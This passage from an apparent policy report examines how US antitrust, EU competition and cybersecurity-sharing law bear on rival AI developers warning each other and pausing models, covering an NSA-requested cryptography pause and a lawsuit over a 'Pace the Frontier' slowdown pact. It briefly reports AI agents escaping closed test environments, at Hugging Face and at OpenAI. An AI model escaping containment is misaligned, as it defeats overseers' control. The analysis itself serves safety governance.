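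By Saturday, December 5, the companies and the government were trying to calm people down. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes that day's statements as coordinated, and as an attempt to avoid another round of chaotic warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". The White House circulated their text alongside a statement from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who cited the companies' commitments in the September accord. VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected, so some of the confusion earlier that week may have come from a lack of time to prepare.

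### The reported pause

On December 3, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's summary, the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the NSA, and neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied this.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a republished Reuters story, adds Google to the list. It reports that all three companies had paused, Anthropic in October and Google, in effect, in November. That account depends on two unnamed sources, and VandeHei had written a day earlier that it was unclear whether all of the companies had complied.

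If this account is right, three rivals stopped the same research within weeks of each other. The dates fit separate responses to requests from the same agency better than a coordinated pause. Anthropic apparently stopped weeks before Google did, whereas companies that had made a pact would probably have stopped on the same day, because the first to stop would fall behind.

The request may have made stopping easier, because a company that the NSA asks to stop can expect its American rivals to be asked too, and so has less reason to fear that they will use the time to get ahead. The companies also gave up fairly little, since none of them sells code-breaking. This pause is therefore as weak a precedent as Conficker for holding back a main product.

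Even this narrow pause frustrated AI researchers and cryptographers, according to Geo News, which reports that it set Anthropic back nearly two months. One source compared this delay with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. By that measure, Anthropic had used up about two-thirds of the American lead in this one field, assuming Chinese developers were working on it at full speed. If the lead was four to six months, as Meserole estimated before Congress in June, the share would be between a third and a half.

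The NSA was also considering permanent rules. The proposals it shared with the companies would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, restrict customers' ability to use AI models to find weaknesses, and let the agency see significant results first. Reuters could not establish whether the government meant these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and eventually failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

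Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted the government's role, saying on a podcast that encryption was something of a special case and that officials were right to decide who sees what and when. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI was less accommodating. The companies did not mention a pause. They wrote that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited an argument against slowing research down.

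### Will the discoveries stay in a few laboratories?

That argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, published by Fortune that week, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing legitimate research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making similar ones. The security expert Christopher Soghoian likewise told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

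The companies had an interest in quoting Goldwasser because they want to continue the research. But their own experience supports the argument. Two of them independently found weaknesses within months, and a third was making similar progress. A foreign developer a few months behind would not need a leak to do the same.

The argument is less persuasive about timing. To benefit from a pause, officials only need to keep the discoveries secret until the most important systems have changed their encryption. According to VandeHei, one of their fears was theft by China, which could happen long before anyone there rediscovered the results. A pause leaves less new material to steal. But it also leaves defenders knowing less about how much time they have, because the paused researchers are the people who could have told them how bad the weakness is. Both sides would benefit from a faster move to new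 encryption, and Goldwasser, the NSA and the companies agree on this.

### Contact between the rivals

Anthropic and OpenAI did not explain how they learned of each other's findings. The public evidence shows only that they knew by December 5, when they described both sets of discoveries in one text. They could have talked directly, as they had when they tested each other's models in 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety*, 2025). They could also have used the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, or officials who had received similar reports from both companies could have told each about the other.

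The last route seems most likely, because both companies had been talking to the same agencies for months and released their statement alongside the government's. This is an inference, and a private call between two researchers would have left no public record.

| Episode | Contact between rivals that is on record | What remains inference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited releases of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra | No public account of an agreement | That the developers settled on a common approach |
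| Hugging Face, July | No public account of a private warning | That OpenAI told its rivals before the news broke |
| Cyber defense letter, August | Both companies signed the same text | That they exchanged technical information |
| Appeal by eight companies, December 2 | Both companies signed the same text after private briefings | That they briefed each other |
| Joint statement, December 5 | They agreed on a text and announced the same migration date | That they warned each other when they made the discoveries |
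| Pause in cryptography research | Unnamed sources describe requests from the NSA | That the companies agreed among themselves to stop |

The best-documented contact between the companies was thus over the wording of public statements, which was also the least demanding kind. They may have done much more in private, and they would have had good reasons not to disclose it, including the secrecy of the findings and the legal risk of appearing to act in concert.

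The government filled much of the gap in December. It received reports from competitors, could compare them, and asked several companies to do the same thing at roughly the same time. This worked partly because the NSA already has expertise and authority in cryptography. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with both the technical skill and the staff to test the most advanced models and handle an encryption crisis. There might not be an agency as well prepared to receive a warning about a jump in some other ability, such as designing pathogens or evading human control.

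Relying on the government could also make it harder for developers to warn each other directly. One of the Reuters sources said that under the rules the NSA was considering, some cryptographers from other countries could lose access to their own work because it had been classified. A developer with a classified finding could then warn a rival only through people with clearances, and many of the engineers who would have to act on the warning might not have them.

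## What may rival developers lawfully tell each other?

A safety researcher who wants to warn a competitor will usually have to ask a company lawyer first, and an American lawyer will think of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Congress passed the Act in 1890 to break up the trusts, groups of companies that had stopped competing. Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban many ordinary business contracts, so courts apply it only to agreements that restrain competition unreasonably.

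### What counts as an agreement

A company that decides alone to delay a model or publish a warning does not break Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a suit against telephone companies that had each stayed out of the others' territories. The plaintiffs had described similar behavior but nothing that suggested an agreement.

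Courts can find that rivals made an agreement even without a signature or a reply. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked them to set minimum ticket prices for later showings of their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy because each distributor knew that the others had received the proposal and that it would work only if they all took part.

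AI developers could get into similar trouble by acting alike after a private message. If one developer privately tells three others that a feature is dangerous and all four withdraw it that week, a plaintiff can argue that the message was a proposal and that the others accepted it by withdrawing the feature.

Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Under one, the per se rule, they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, because those kinds almost always harm customers. Fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers all fall under this rule. An agreement to restrict output can too, so a coordinated pause carries much more legal risk than a warning.

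Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, comparing how much competition there is under the agreement with how much there would be without it. The plaintiff first has to show harm, such as higher prices or less innovation, and usually fails. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies can point to benefits for competition, and the plaintiff can respond that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

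### Who can sue

The Justice Department can bring civil suits and prosecute deliberate cartels as crimes. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the same standards through its own statute. State attorneys general can sue under federal law or their states' antitrust laws. Customers, competitors and employees can also sue if an agreement injured their business or property, and those who win receive three times their loss plus legal fees.

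These treble damages make even a small legal risk expensive. If an unlawful agreement among three developers cost customers $200 million, the developers would owe $600 million, and the customers could collect all of it from any one of them. A federal agency's assurance that it won't sue does not stop anyone else from suing. Four AI developers already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down.

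A private plaintiff still has to prove a loss. Customers might lose out if two developers know each other's prices, but it is hard to see what customers lose when both developers fix the same jailbreak.

### When sharing information breaks the law

Competitors can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price each had charged a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation because the exchange kept prices stable in a market that a few sellers dominated. *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) involved wallboard makers that phoned each other to check price quotes. In that case, the Court said such exchanges do not always harm competition and can make a market more efficient. Courts now generally judge information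 exchanges under the rule of reason.

In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court let an employee's case proceed against oil companies that had shared detailed salary data. The court considered how concentrated the market was and whether the data were current, specific and unavailable to the public. All of these factors weigh against an urgent warning between AI developers, because there are few frontier developers and a good warning is current, specific and confidential.

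A warning about jailbreaks is legally safer to share because a developer can't use it to decide how much to charge. But if a developer learns that a rival will not release its next model until June, it has less reason to hurry, and customers may wait longer for both models. Research plans are also sensitive, because a developer that hears a competitor has abandoned a line of research can spend less on that research without falling behind.

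### The 2014 policy statement

Companies once had the same worry about computer security. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission found that some companies hesitated to share threat information, especially with competitors, because of legal advice. In April 2014 the agencies responded with their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, in which they wrote that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

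The agencies said they would consider why companies were sharing information, what kind it was, and whether sharing it was likely to harm competition. One of their examples was a threat signature, a string of data that identifies a piece of malicious software. A company that receives one can block the software but learns nothing about the sender's prices, output or business plans. Bill Baer, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, called properly designed sharing "an antitrust no-brainer", according to Nextgov's *Justice, FTC offer new encouragement for information sharing* (2014).

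The statement relied on a letter the Justice Department sent in October 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that serves the energy industry. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange best practices and information about vulnerabilities, and perhaps eventually details of attacks as they happened. The department had no objection as long as the companies limited the exchange to security and did not discuss prices, purchasing or future product innovation.

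That last condition is awkward for AI developers, because warning a rival about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals information about a future product.

In two letters from 1998, the department approved companies' plans to share ways of repairing computers that would misread the year 2000. In one letter, it noted that it would be concerned if the companies used the program to agree not to deal with certain suppliers. Similarly, when AI developers respond to adversarial distillation, describing a suspicious account to a rival is legally much safer than agreeing with the rival to deny service to that account.

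The policy statement provided no safe harbor or protection from liability, as the law firm Venable points out in *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014). It described how the FTC and DOJ intended to enforce the law but did not bind courts.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under its antitrust exemption, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The exemption also covers help with preventing, investigating or mitigating a threat, so it protects some joint fixes as well as warnings. It applies in private lawsuits too.

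The Act does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It also does not protect exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or information about "future competitive planning". Before sharing anything, a company must remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat.

As of December 5, 2026, the Act is in force, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress later restored it, but it lapsed again at the end of January and returned in early February, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* reports that the February renewal applied retroactively from the first expiry. A temporary spending bill then moved the deadline from September 30, 2026, to December 11, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily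 extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

The next extension is uncertain. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, while the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, wants any long renewal to include free-speech limits on the federal cybersecurity agency. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, describes another temporary spending bill as Congress's most likely course, and such a bill could extend the Act into February or March.

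The Act continues to protect exchanges that companies made before it lapsed. But a lapse still creates uncertainty for anyone deciding whether to share information while it lasts. An engineer who wanted to send a warning in October 2025 could not have known that Congress would renew the protection retroactively four months later.

### Which AI warnings the Act covers

The Act's protection depends on two definitions. The U.S. Code (2020) defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of the system or the information in it. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify such a threat, including a security vulnerability or a way of exploiting one.

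A developer is probably protected if it tells a rival about a flaw in test software they both use, or passes on the internet addresses used by someone trying to steal its models. A warning about escaped agents should also be protected if it describes the security hole they used, even though no human attacker was involved.

Jailbreaks are harder to classify because the safety training they defeat usually exists to stop a model from giving harmful answers, while the Act is about protecting computer systems. A prompt that makes an agent hand over a user's private files fits the definition better than one that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison.

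The Act may not cover adversarial distillation, because it excludes actions that only violate a consumer's terms of service or license, and a distiller may do nothing more than open an account and ask many questions. A developer could argue that the accounts were fraudulent, or that a business contract is not a consumer one, but it could not be sure of winning.

The Act probably does not cover a dangerous capability that a developer finds in testing. The ability to help design a pathogen, for example, is neither a flaw in a computer system nor an attack on one. If the capability is hacking, the developer can share the particular software flaws its model found, but the Act probably doesn't cover the news that an unreleased model can find them. That news may also count as information about future competitive planning.

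A warning that the Act doesn't cover can still be lawful, but its sender has to rely on the rule of reason and the logic behind the 2014 statement, without statutory protection.

### Five messages, from low to high risk

A well-meaning safety team could send any of the following messages. The ranking applies the agencies' reasoning on cybersecurity to AI, and a court might draw the lines somewhat differently.

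| Message to a rival's safety team | Legal risk | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Our agents got out through this flaw in the test software you also use. Here is how to close it." | Lowest | It is technical, concerns a security flaw, and probably falls under the 2015 Act |
| "These prompts defeat our model's safety training. Try them on yours." | Low | It reveals almost nothing about business plans, but the Act may not cover it |
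| "Our new model gave testers real help with designing a pathogen. Check yours." | Moderate | It has a clear safety purpose but reveals what an unreleased product can do |
| "We plan to release ours in March, to business customers first. When is yours due?" | High | It shares future plans and asks for the rival's plans in return |
| "We will hold ours back until June if you hold yours." | Highest | It proposes an agreement to restrict output |

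The sender can make the pathogen message legally safer by leaving out the model's size, training method and release date. Or it could send only the test and recommend that the rival run it on its own newest model. The rival might guess why, but it would learn less about the sender's product. These omissions also protect the sender's lead, so its lawyers and product team would probably give the same advice.

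A developer can announce its release date publicly, which helps customers plan and doesn't require asking a competitor for anything. If software companies need to finish repairs before a model comes out, the developer can tell them the date without telling its rivals.

A conversation is harder to control than a written message. Two engineers might start by discussing a flaw in their test software and end up comparing launch schedules. A written agenda or a neutral person on the call reduces this risk, but either takes time to arrange if the companies haven't done so beforehand.

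### Why certainty is slow to get

In December 2024, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew their Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, published in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies judged joint projects and said that they would not normally challenge most collaborations whose participants had no more than 20% of the market. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the withdrawal made the uncertainty worse. The 2014 statement takes much of its analysis from the withdrawn guidelines, although the court decisions it cites remain law.

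The loss may matter less to the largest developers than to others. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum would almost certainly have exceeded the 20% limit together, so the protection would not have covered a joint arrangement among them.

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed plan. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2013, for example, its staff advised a group of money transmitters that a proposed information exchange was unlikely to harm competition. Neither a letter nor an opinion prevents a private suit, and Just Security notes that both procedures often take months, which is too slow for a developer that needs to warn others of a danger within a day.

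Advance reviews are more useful for a standing arrangement. The Electric Power Research Institute asked about its program in advance, and the agencies were still relying on the answer 14 years later. AI developers could ask the same way about a procedure for urgent warnings. The process takes months, and the Forum's members have had more than enough time to complete it since the Forum launched.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government within 90 days of signing a written agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual loss, rather than triple that amount. The government then publishes the participants' names and the venture's general purpose.

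Just Security argues that this is a poor fit because fast-moving safety work often has no formal contract. That objection is strong for a phone call between two researchers who have just found the same flaw, but weaker for an arrangement such as the Forum's, which already has a written agreement. The law's definition of a joint venture includes exchanging research information, so a standing warning system might qualify. Participants who shared a discovery outside the system's stated purpose would still lack the law's protection.

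### Is antitrust law the main obstacle?

A Just Security article calls antitrust fears "a central factor" that keeps AI developers from working together on safety. Its evidence is that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested for years that the law is a barrier, and that employees at leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns off the record. It also relies on Meserole's testimony that the Forum's members had not discussed how to counter distillation. The article was written by people who had developed a legislative proposal on the subject and contributed to a bill that would change the law, so they had reason to emphasize the legal problem.

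Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case can deter developers, whether or not their fears are well founded. In-house lawyers have reason to be cautious, because they get little credit for approving a harmless message but may lose their jobs if a message they approve leads to a treble-damages suit. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what safety coordination the law allows.

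But developers have cooperated more than this account would predict. In a 2024 analysis cited by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, thought that without guidance or a safe harbor, company lawyers were unlikely to allow significant communication between ordinary employees of rival firms. The following year, the Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They did so although Congress had not changed the law for them and the agencies had withdrawn guidance without replacing it. Just Security accepts that existing law presumably permits some sharing and that competition and personal rivalries may also hold companies back.

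Rivalry and fear of antitrust law could each explain why developers are cautious about talking to each other, but the two explanations predict different things about distillation. Rivalry gives developers little reason not to discuss how to stop outsiders from copying their models, so fear of antitrust law seems the better explanation for their caution.

After the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, OpenAI could have told its competitors how its agents had escaped. The antitrust risk was small, and the 2015 Act was in force. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI told them. If it stayed silent, embarrassment, fear of liability or the confusion of the first few days would explain that better than antitrust law.

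Developers might not warn each other about new capabilities because the law is unclear or because a warning would help a rival catch up. Silence is consistent with both explanations, so it can't show which is right. Clearer law would probably lead to more cooperation against distillation, but it would do less to encourage capability warnings, because developers would still have a competitive reason to withhold them.

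### Information exchange in the European Union

American developers with European customers must also follow European Union competition law. Hua and Belfield (2021) explain in *AI & Antitrust* that Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of Section 1. It can apply to any foreign company that does business in the EU, and fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. European courts do not triple damages, but private claims can still cost more than the fine. Hua and Belfield cite a £14 billion British claim against Mastercard in a case where the European Commission had imposed no fine. The parties later settled for £200 million.

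EU law is stricter than American law about receiving information from competitors. If a company takes part in an exchange of commercially sensitive information with competitors and stays in the market, the courts presume that it has used what it learned. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting could be enough for this presumption to apply. A developer that receives a rival's release date without asking for it should object clearly and keep a record of the objection, because ignoring the message may not protect it.

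Article 101(3) exempts some agreements that improve products or promote technical progress, provided that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, the restriction is necessary, and substantial competition remains. Hua and Belfield think developers can structure safety cooperation so that it raises no serious concerns, and they mention that incident sharing benefits everyone involved. A technical warning about a flaw should be legally safe in both the EU and the US if it leaves out commercial plans.

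### Trade secrets and contracts

A warning that complies with antitrust law can still break a contract. The 2015 Act does not change existing contracts, trade secrets or other intellectual property rights. If an AI developer learns of a flaw through a customer or a cloud provider, its contract with that company may forbid it to tell anyone else. Linux companies faced the same restriction in 2017 under their separate confidentiality agreements with Intel.

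A developer can reveal its own trade secrets, but American law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A safety team that emails a training method to a competitor without a confidentiality agreement could lose its company's trade secret rights to the method. The competitor's lawyers may also prefer that its researchers not open the email, because the sender may accuse the competitor of theft if it later develops a similar method on its own.

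An individual engineer has even less freedom. Federal law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. That protection doesn't cover an engineer who shares a trade secret with a friend at a rival developer, however urgent the danger.

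## May rival developers lawfully agree to hold a model back?

No court has ruled on an agreement among AI developers to hold back their models. Under current American law, such an agreement would be risky even if its only purpose were safety. A developer that warns its rivals leaves each of them free to decide what to do, but developers that agree to a pause give up some of that freedom, and customers get new models later or not at all. A coordinated pause is in form an agreement to limit output, and courts usually apply the per se rule to such agreements.

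### How courts treat limits on output

The Supreme Court's best-known statement on output limits is in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sports, had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Court wrote that judges ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits outright "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It made an exception for the NCAA because teams have to agree on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players, before they have a game to sell. The Court therefore gave the NCAA's plan a full review under the rule of reason, but still ruled against it after finding that it had reduced the number of televised games and raised their price.

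AI developers can't easily claim that exception, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' consent. Felstead notes that the same opinion mentions another possible exception, for arrangements that judges have little experience with. The Court didn't rely on it, but it suits AI developers better, because judges have no experience with a safety pause in AI.

Antitrust enforcers have also pursued agreements that, like a pause in training, leave today's products on sale and only slow their improvement. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would be trying to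 make their products safer, which is a much better purpose than holding back cleaner technology, but it may not be a defense.

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It reasoned that Congress had already decided, by passing the Act, that competition benefits the public, and that judges could not reopen the question for one profession.

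Developers who say that racing each other makes AI dangerous are making nearly the same argument as the engineers. They might have better evidence, but that would not necessarily help, because the Court rejected the type of argument and not just the society's evidence for it.

### The case for a narrow pause

The developers' best counterargument is that they still compete on price, quality and everything else, and have agreed only that nobody will sell a model that fails a particular test until its developer has fixed the problem. This argument doesn't claim that competition itself is dangerous. A narrow pause would cover only models with a known danger, and it would end, whereas the engineers' rule covered every project, however safe, for as long as the code was in force. Companies in many industries agree on safety standards, and courts usually judge those agreements under the rule of reason.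 Customers also can't easily test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a common standard may give them something they want to buy.

Felstead adds that the worst risks of frontier AI fall largely on people who bought nothing from the developers, and that a court might therefore treat a monitored pause more leniently. The argument is morally strong but legally awkward, because the rule of reason weighs benefits to competition, and preventing a pandemic is not one. The point about customers fits the law better, although it is a stronger argument for delaying a sale than for stopping research.

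Courts should probably judge a narrow pause under the rule of reason, since they are supposed to keep the per se rule for agreements that experience has shown to be harmful. But they might not give the developers a full hearing. They sometimes take only a "quick look" at an agreement if anyone with a basic grasp of economics would see the harm, and expect the companies to justify it at once. Even a developer that expected to win would have to consider the risk of years of litigation.

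Developers could also undermine a defensible pause by attaching commercial terms to it. Agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models, to pay for more testing, would be price fixing. Agreeing that one developer would wait to enter the business market while another stayed out of the consumer market would be dividing customers. Felstead expects courts to condemn both kinds of agreement per se, however good the intentions.

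### Alaga and Schuett's scheme

Felstead considers the plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), the most developed proposal for a pause. It has five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
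3. The other developers receive notice of the failure and stop work on their own similar models. They hold back related research too.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability, and the developers put precautions in place.
5. The developers resume work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

A developer could take the second step alone without much legal risk. The third is harder to defend, because a company would stop work after a rival's model failed a test, even if its own model had failed none. The scheme also depends on what counts as a similar model. If the term covers every model of about the same size, one failed test could stop most of the industry. Developers could reduce the legal risk by agreeing that a notice obliges them only to run the same test on their own models. Each would then decide for itself how to respond. They would lose some protection,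 since a test can miss a dangerous capability.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

| Version | What the developers commit to | Felstead's assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they would face public pressure to pause | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have a third party test their models, to notify each other of failures, and to pause | Considerable risk that a court condemns it per se |
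| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, under which each pauses if its own model or another developer's fails | More defensible, but one firm's failure still limits another's output |
| Legal requirement | Obeying a law or regulation that requires a pause | No violation, because the law compels the pause |

A company's voluntary promise can become an agreement when the company carries it out. OpenAI's charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing without breaking Section 1, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two companies would then have an agreement. The charter is vague about which projects qualify and when, so this may never happen.

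The mutual auditor doesn't fully solve the problem, because the contracts are separate only in form. Each developer that signed with the auditor would know that the plan needed the others, as the film distributors did in *Interstate Circuit*.

The auditor's independence would still help. Felstead thinks objective tests, which leave the auditor no discretion, would give developers a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. He also asks whether the auditor could qualify as a standards organization, because a 2004 law guarantees such organizations the rule of reason. But the law doesn't extend that guarantee to companies that help set a standard, so it would help the auditor more than it would help the developers.

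For the fourth version, the law has to require the pause; encouragement from officials is not enough. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint program to buy surplus gasoline, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Likewise, the NSA's reported requests to pause cryptography research would not have protected the developers if they had then agreed among themselves how long to wait.

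### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff prove the agreement. Developers need a clear commitment so that each knows what the others have promised, but its text would also give a court the terms. They have to notify each other when a model fails, which creates a record of messages between competitors. To verify the pause, they have to collect evidence that everyone has stopped, which a plaintiff could use to show that everyone complied. If they also agree on a penalty for any firm that resumes early, they can hardly say that each was acting independently.

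Developers could reduce the legal risk by settling for a loose understanding with no inspections, which would be harder to prove. But it would also be less likely to last, because each company would worry that the others had secretly resumed work. Keeping the agreement secret would be a poor solution too, since prosecutors would find it much easier to present a hidden agreement as an ordinary cartel.

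### When two firms each announce a pause

Suppose developer A announces that it will stop training any model that fails a certain biology test until it has fixed the problem. Developer B reads this, likes it and publishes a similar policy a week later. Both companies' new models then fail in the same month, and both companies stop training them. This is lawful parallel conduct, even though B copied the idea from A, because each company acted on a result from its own model and would have stopped whatever the other did.

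Now suppose A announces that it will stop if B stops, and B replies that afternoon that it will stop if A does. Because each promise depends on the other, a plaintiff would call the first an offer and the second an acceptance. The companies could answer that they were only describing their own plans, and they might win, because the law allows a company to take its rivals' likely reactions into account. That answer would no longer be believable if their engineers then settled the date by phone and arranged to inspect each other's data centers.

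Anthropic has already written, in its June essay, which Felstead quotes, that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A private plaintiff would need more than this statement, because one company cannot make an agreement alone. The FTC has somewhat broader powers and can act against an invitation that nobody accepts. In 2006 it settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, after Valassis's chief executive used a call with investors to tell its only rival how the two companies could end a price war.

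Plaintiffs could use the usual argument for coordination as evidence of an agreement. When courts decide whether similar behavior came from an agreement, they look for, among other things, actions that would have hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Developers have often explained that a company that stops alone loses ground and achieves little. If several of them later stopped together, a plaintiff could quote those explanations to argue that none would have stopped without an agreement.

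A developer accused of colluding with rivals can respond by showing that it had its own reason to stop. OpenAI had such a reason in September 2026. Fortune reported that it paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped from a closed test environment.

### The July letter and the September replies

A lawsuit is now testing when public discussion becomes an agreement. The suit relies partly on "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that employees of the leading developers published on July 28, 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the letter as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but they wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that society might need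 "the option to buy time".

By August 2 the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now works at Safe Superintelligence. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. These endorsements matter more in an antitrust case than most of the signatures, because an engineer who signs a letter does not normally commit an employer to anything.

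The letter is still weak evidence of an unlawful agreement, because its signatories were asking the government to act. Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may lobby together even for a law that would restrict competition. But a judge can admit the lobbying as evidence of the companies' intent. The signatories wrote that competitive pressure kept any company from slowing down alone, and a plaintiff could use that statement to argue that the companies would slow down only together.

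On Saturday, September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out a three-part plan for slowing AI development. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that it came out in the morning and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by night. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported the idea. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the developers their chips, had objected to slowing down.

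Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the companies, and that the government would at least need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

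A slowdown tends to keep competitors in their current order, so outsiders have reason to be suspicious when the leader proposes one. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be entirely sincere, but a judge would be right to ask who benefits from a slowdown.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California on September 18, six days after the essay. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that they live in Florida and California and pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers and are asking for triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

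The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* argue that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers will get less for their money. AP reports that the plaintiffs object to private companies making this decision together, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if such agreements control its safety.

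Under *Professional Engineers*, the companies could lose even if their concern about safety is sincere, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that the companies invented the danger. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't claim they did.

Nearly all the evidence was public, which is unusual for a conspiracy case. The plaintiffs have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They say Amodei's essay was the proposal, the replies were the acceptance, and later statements such as Lehane's were the confirmation. They also treat the discussion of a waiver as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as proof of intent.

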